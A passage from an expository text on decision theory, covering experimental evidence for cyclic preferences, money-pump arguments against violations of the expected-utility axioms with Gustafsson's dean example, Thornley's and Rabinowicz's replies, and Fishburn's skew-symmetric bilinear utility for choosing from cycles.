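Birnbaum estimated how many students had cyclic preferences and not just cyclic answers. His model assumes that each student's true preferences follow one of the eight possible patterns and stay the same in both rounds, and that each question has its own error rate. Repeating the questions allowed him to estimate the error rates, because in this model a student who changes her answer must have made an error one of the two times.

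He found convincing evidence of cycles in three of the 11 sets, all in the opposite direction to the cycle produced by choosing the likelier winner. The estimated share of students with this cycle was 51%, 34% and 38% in these sets, and averaged 18% over all 11. Butler (2020), in *Intransitive preferences or choice errors?*, replied that the reanalysis generally supports the original evidence, and that he and Pogrebna had not committed to a direction for the cycles.

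The estimate of 51% is for the set with 59 cycles, where the model fits poorly. The model's estimate of the share with the opposite cycle in that set is 37%, with a confidence interval from 0 to 52%, although no student gave that pattern twice. Of the 59 students who cycled in the first round, 33 gave a different pattern in the second, while only 13 others switched to the cycle. If true preferences had stayed the same, about as many students should have switched each way. Birnbaum notes that ranking the lotteries between the rounds may have changed the students' preferences, since a ranking is always transitive. Experimenters who repeat questions to measure errors should therefore leave the ranking until the end.

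## Judging whether a cycle is a fault in the chooser

The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem identifies which rankings of lotteries have an expected-utility representation. It doesn't imply that anyone ought to have such a ranking, so a person with a strict cycle can accept the theorem and keep her cycle. The usual argument against her, known as the money pump, is that a trader could lead her round the cycle, charge her at every step and return her to the lottery she started with.

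### Trading round a cycle

Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, imagines a dean in 1955 offering a candidate three contracts: a full professorship at $5,000, an associate professorship at $5,500 and an assistant professorship at $6,000. The candidate prefers full to associate and associate to assistant, because the higher rank costs her only $500 each time. But she prefers assistant to full, because $1,000 is worth more to her than the rank. She starts with the full professorship, and the dean charges $20 per exchange.

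| Exchange | She gives up | She gets | Paid so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | full | assistant | $20 |
| 2 | assistant | associate | $40 |
| 3 | associate | full | $60 |

She now has her first contract back and is $60 poorer, and the dean can start again.

A cycle of length n takes n exchanges per round, so k rounds cost her k × n × the fee. At a fixed fee, a longer cycle therefore costs more per round. But Rabinowicz points out in *Money Pump with Foresight* that the fee must be small enough that she still prefers each new option after everything she has already paid, and long cycles often consist of slight preferences, for which she would pay only a tiny fee. One of Rabinowicz's examples is a lawn that people cross to save time. One more crossing never does visible damage, so it always seems worthwhile, but after enough crossings the lawn looks so bad that no crossings at all would have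 been better. If that takes 1,000 crossings, the cycle has 1,001 steps. At a cent per step, a full round costs about $10, much less than the dean's three exchanges.

### Looking ahead

The candidate could avoid this loss if she knew the dean's plan. She must know it for the argument to work, because losing money to someone who knows more than you do isn't irrational.

She can reason backwards from the last exchange, where she would swap associate for full. Accepting the second exchange would therefore leave her with full and $60 poorer, while refusing it would leave her with assistant and $20 poorer. She prefers the latter, so she would refuse. The first exchange is therefore a choice between full and assistant less $20, and she accepts it. She pays once and ends with a contract she prefers to her original one. Rabinowicz shows that this reasoning stops the pump before the end of the first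 round, whatever the length of the cycle.

He had once thought that this settled the matter, but in 1997 he found a pump that works on people who look ahead. The dean now has three meetings with the candidate, and if she refuses an offer, he repeats it at the next meeting. Her final position depends only on how many exchanges she makes:

| Exchanges made | Final position |
|---|---|
| 0 | full |
| 1 | assistant, less $20 |
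| 2 | associate, less $40 |
| 3 | full, less $60 |

She prefers each row to the one above it. At the last meeting, she will accept whatever offer is made. At the second, she knows this, so accepting leads to one more exchange in total than refusing, which she prefers. The same is true at the first meeting. She therefore makes all three exchanges and pays $60, although she foresaw the whole sequence. The proof covers cycles of any length and any number of rounds.

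A weak point of this argument is that the candidate must trust herself to reason well at the later meetings even if she has just refused an offer she should have accepted. Gustafsson describes a pump, which he and Rabinowicz published in 2020, that avoids this problem by having the dean ask for the money first. The dean will make up to three offers, and accepting one ends the meeting. He first offers to leave her alone with the full professorship for $20. If she refuses, he offers to exchange the full professorship for an associate professorship for free. If she refuses that too, he offers to exchange the full professorship for an assistant professorship, also for free.

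She would accept the last offer, because she prefers assistant to full. At the second offer, she is therefore choosing between associate and assistant, and she would take associate. At the first, she is choosing between full minus $20 and associate, so she pays the $20. She could have kept the full professorship without paying anything by refusing all three offers.

| Pump | Offers in one round, for a cycle of length n | Payments | Works if she looks ahead? |
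|---|---|---|---|
| Trading stops at the first refusal | up to n | n if she doesn't look ahead | no |
| The dean repeats refused offers | n | n | yes |
| The dean asks for the money first | up to n | 1 | yes |

In the last pump, a longer cycle requires more offers but doesn't increase the loss. According to Gustafsson, the size of the loss doesn't matter, because any payment for something the chooser could have kept for free shows that something is wrong.

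### Whether exploitable means irrational

Rabinowicz doesn't draw that conclusion, even though he invented the pump that works on people with foresight. He compares the person with a married couple. Say they own a painting. The wife prefers a rug to the painting and the painting to a lamp, while the husband prefers the lamp to the rug. A dealer can let her swap the painting for the rug, let him swap the rug for the lamp, and let her swap the lamp for the painting, charging a fee each time. The couple lose money, but neither has cyclic preferences or makes a mistake. Rabinowicz thinks a person's decisions at different times are like the decisions of the two spouses. It is desirable for her to control her later choices, but rationality doesn't require it.

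The comparison is imperfect because the couple lose money by disagreeing with each other. The candidate has the same preferences at every meeting, so her earlier and later selves do not disagree. Gustafsson makes this point against a similar comparison with the Prisoner's Dilemma.

Rabinowicz's other argument is harder to answer. We can judge a preference by the reasons for it as well as by its consequences, and there can be good reasons for every preference in a cycle. Gustafsson's own example is a coffee drinker who can't taste the difference between one lump of sugar and two, or between two and three, but can taste the difference between one and three. When she can't taste a difference, she prefers less sugar, and when she can, she prefers the sweeter cup. She therefore prefers one lump to two, two to three, and three to one. A money pump shows that these preferences could cost her money,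 but not which of them is mistaken.

She could also make a plan and stick to it, a policy that Edward McClennen called resolute choice. The candidate would plan to refuse all three of the dean's offers and keep the full professorship for free. But the plan would require her to refuse the assistant professorship at the last offer, although she prefers it. Gustafsson considers it irrational to choose against one's own preference at the moment of choice. McClennen answers that adopting the plan changes the preference. Gustafsson replies that she has then escaped the pump by giving up her cycle, which is the change the argument was meant to support.

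### Pumps for the axioms

Gustafsson tries to defend all four axioms in this way. His money pumps share several assumptions:

- It is irrational to pay knowingly for something you could have kept for free.
- A strict preference survives some small cost.
- Whether a choice is rational doesn't depend on options that are no longer available. Gustafsson calls this decision-tree separability.
- If a set of preferences would force someone to be irrational in some possible situation, it is irrational in every situation. It therefore doesn't matter that few people meet such a dean.

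The table shows the main additional assumptions.

| Requirement | Additional assumptions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| No strict cycles | none | money pump |
| Completeness | caution when a later choice is between unranked options; small losses on either side leave such options unranked | money pump |
| Transitivity | completeness; a small loss breaks any indifference | money pump |
| Independence, as in Jensen's axiom | completeness, transitivity and a dominance principle | money pump |
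| Continuity | completeness, transitivity and independence; it is irrational to pay a fixed sum for an arbitrarily small change in probability | "almost" a money pump |

The argument for transitivity turns other violations into strict cycles. If someone prefers A to B and B to C but is indifferent between A and C, adding a small charge to A makes them prefer C to A with the charge. They still prefer A with the charge to B, so they now have a cycle of three strict preferences.

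Allais's choices need a different money pump, because someone who prefers A to B and, in the scaled-down version, D to C has no cycle to exploit. Gustafsson adapts one from Howard Raiffa. She starts with a coin toss between B and C, the two gambles she likes less. After the toss, the trader will offer to exchange B for A, or C for D, for two cents. She would accept either offer, so she expects to end up with a coin toss between A and D, less two cents. But the two tosses are the same lottery, so she would be paying two cents for nothing. Before the toss, the trader offers to go away for one cent, and she pays. This argument assumes that the same chances of slightly smaller prizes are worse, but it doesn't assume completeness or transitivity.

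We can extend this pump to any inconsistent list. The trader finds the weights that make the list's difference vectors sum to zero and draws one of the comparisons at random, using those weights as probabilities. He gives the person the lottery she refused in that comparison and offers to exchange it for the one she chose, for two cents. The exchanges again leave every prize as likely as before, so she would rather pay one cent at the start than two cents later. She loses one cent however many comparisons the contradiction involves. With m outcomes, the trader has to prepare at most m exchanges, because a minimal inconsistent set has at most m comparisons.

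Continuity is the hard case because a violation need not lead to a certain loss. Gustafsson's example is someone who prefers two candy bars to one, and one to sudden death, but won't accept any chance of death to get the second bar. If she has a lottery that gives her two bars with probability 0.999999 and otherwise kills her, she will pay a fixed sum to get two bars for certain, and she will pay the same sum if the risk is a million times smaller. But her money does buy a lower risk of death. Gustafsson therefore needs a further principle, that it is irrational to pay a fixed sum for an arbitrarily small change in probability. He admits that this principle may be less plausible than the ban on paying for nothing, and that someone who finds death infinitely worse might reasonably reject it.

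No finite series of offers could exploit someone who ranks lotteries lexicographically. The series involves only finitely many comparisons, and some expected-utility maximiser would make the same choices in all of them. An expected-utility maximiser who reasons backwards from the last offer never pays for something she could have kept for free.

### Preferences with gaps

Gustafsson assumes completeness when he argues for the other three axioms, so much of his case depends on his argument for completeness. The person who prefers a 61% chance of $500 to a 60% chance, but doesn't rank either against a sure $100, could exchange the 61% chance for the $100, and then the $100 for the 60% chance. Neither exchange goes against her preferences, but together they leave her worse off. However, nothing forces her to make them, and Gustafsson agrees that this is not yet a convincing money pump.

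His stronger version has four offers. If she starts with a 62% chance of $500, the trader can offer her these in turn, and accepting one ends the trading:

1. a 61% chance of $500
2. a 60% chance of $500
3. $100
4. $99

At the fourth offer she might take the $99 or keep the 62% chance, since she doesn't rank them. Refusing the third offer could therefore leave her with $99, and it can't lead to anything she prefers to $100, so, being cautious, she would take the $100. At the second offer, she then chooses between a 60% chance and $100, and might take either. Refusing the first offer could therefore leave her with a 60% chance, and it can't lead to anything she prefers to the 61% chance. So she accepts the 61% chance, although she could have kept the 62% chance.

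The philosopher Elliott Thornley argues that no theorem shows that an agent without an expected-utility representation must choose dominated options, which are worse for it in some respect than others it could have had and better in none. The representation theorems aren't about such losses, and money-pump arguments depend on assumptions that one can reject. He answers the money pump for completeness with a policy of never choosing an option you like less than one you have already turned down. Under this policy, the person who has refused $100 won't take $99, and after refusing the 61% chance she won't take the 60% chance. She can safely refuse the first offer. Thornley also proves that someone who looks ahead and has transitive strict preferences can always follow the policy without choosing against a preference.

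The best reply is in Gustafsson's book, which discusses policies of this kind. When the person chooses between $99 and a 62% chance, the $100 is gone, and Gustafsson argues that letting it influence her is like throwing good money after bad. By decision-tree separability, she is no less rational if she takes the $99. He concludes that refusing the $100 was already irrational, even if she was certain she would not take the $99 later.

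That last step is hard to accept, because separability doesn't forbid her to use the policy to choose between options she doesn't rank. It implies only that rationality doesn't require her to follow the policy. If she reliably uses it, she loses nothing, so Thornley's policy shows that incomplete preferences need not lead to losses. Whether they are irrational anyway depends on Gustafsson's stronger claim about the first refusal.

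Thornley is also right that, without completeness, Gustafsson's arguments don't establish the other three axioms in full. But the money pumps against strict cycles and Allais's choices use only strict preferences, so they would still work. Someone whose preferences have a multi-utility representation has neither strict cycles nor Allais's preferences, so these pumps don't apply to her.

### Choosing from a cycle

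Another worry about cycles is that they leave a person with no best option to choose. Whichever contract the candidate picks, she prefers another. Fishburn nevertheless calls the aversion to cyclic preferences in individuals "unjustified", because reasonable people sometimes have them. In *Nontransitive Preferences in Decision Theory*, Fishburn (1991) notes that many economists and decision theorists insist on transitivity, and that even behavioural decision theorists often attribute violations to faulty experiments or careless choices.

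His alternative to expected utility uses a function φ that compares two lotteries directly. Germain Kreweras first described it in 1961, and Fishburn proved a representation theorem for it in 1982, according to *Totally Convex Preferences for Gambles*. A person prefers p to q exactly when φ(p, q) is positive, where

φ(p, q) = Σ p(x)·q(y)·φ(x, y), summed over all pairs of outcomes x and y.

The function is skew-symmetric, meaning φ(y, x) = −φ(x, y), and bilinear, meaning it averages over the probabilities in each lottery. Expected utility is the special case φ(x, y) = u(x) − u(y).

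For the dean's candidate, let φ be 1 for full over associate, 1 for associate over assistant, and 2 for assistant over full. Now consider a lottery that gives her full with probability ¼, associate with probability ½ and assistant with probability ¼. Its comparison with each contract comes to zero:

- with full: ½ × (−1) + ¼ × 2 = 0
- with associate: ¼ × 1 + ¼ × (−1) = 0
- with assistant: ¼ × (−2) + ½ × 1 = 0

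She is therefore indifferent between this lottery and each contract or mixture of contracts, so nothing on the menu is better. For any cycle of three outcomes, we can find such a lottery by making the probability of each outcome proportional to the value of φ between the other two.

With more outcomes, a best lottery still exists by von Neumann's minimax theorem, which Fishburn applies to choice from cycles. Suppose two players each pick a lottery, p and q, and the second pays the first φ(p, q). Because the game is symmetric, neither player has an advantage, and the theorem guarantees a lottery that never loses on average. In rock-paper-scissors, this lottery gives each move a probability of ⅓. Fishburn also proposed this method for elections, with majority margins as the payments. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (2015) reports that the resulting lottery is almost always unique and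 that linear programming finds it efficiently.

*SSB utility theory* (1984) drops independence as well as transitivity. If the candidate's preferences satisfied independence, she could have no best lottery, because every lottery gives some contract a positive probability, and replacing that contract with the one she prefers to it would improve the lottery. In the example, independence fails when we mix full and associate each equally with assistant. She prefers full to associate, but φ is −½ for the mixture with full against the mixture with associate, so she prefers the mixture with associate.

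A best mixture doesn't protect her from the dean either, because he can refuse to offer it. Even if she gets it, the draw leaves her with one of the three contracts, and she will again prefer another.

### Describing outcomes more finely

Whether a person has a cycle depends partly on how we describe her options. Fishburn gives an example with four equally likely states:

| Bet | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 |
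|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10,000 | $9,000 | $8,000 | $7,000 |
| 2 | $9,000 | $8,000 | $7,000 | $10,000 |
| 3 | $8,000 | $7,000 | $10,000 | $9,000 |
| 4 | $7,000 | $10,000 | $9,000 | $8,000 |

Each bet pays more than the next in three of the four states, and bet 4 pays more than bet 1 in three. Someone who prefers whichever bet pays more in more states therefore has a cycle of length four. But all four bets are the same lottery, so we can't state her preferences if we describe the bets only by their probabilities.

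Describing the outcomes in more detail can also remove a cycle. Gustafsson discusses an example of John Broome's in which a person prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to staying at home. She might explain that staying at home is cowardly when the alternative is mountaineering, but not when it is Rome. "Home instead of Rome" and "home instead of mountaineering" are then different outcomes, and her preferences no longer form a cycle.

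The trouble is that this works for every cycle. If the description of each outcome includes the alternative that the person turned down, a cycle of n sure outcomes becomes n comparisons between 2n different outcomes. No outcome appears twice, so some utility function fits whatever the person chooses. Money pumps fail too, because the dean's candidate can say that a full professorship she paid for is a different outcome from the one she could have kept for free. Money pumps also assume that a person can move from one outcome to the next, which may be impossible for some outcomes (*a confusion about preference orderings*, an online discussion).

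Gustafsson proposes treating two outcomes as the same exactly when rationality requires indifference between them. Broome's traveller may reasonably care about being a coward, but not about the mere fact that mountaineering was available. If she prefers mountaineering to staying at home even when staying at home wouldn't make her a coward, the cycle returns. Gustafsson's rule makes it possible to violate the axioms again, but only once someone has decided which differences a reasonable person may care about, and the axioms don't determine which those are. The more differences we allow, the fewer preferences expected utility rules out, and the less we can infer from one choice about the next.
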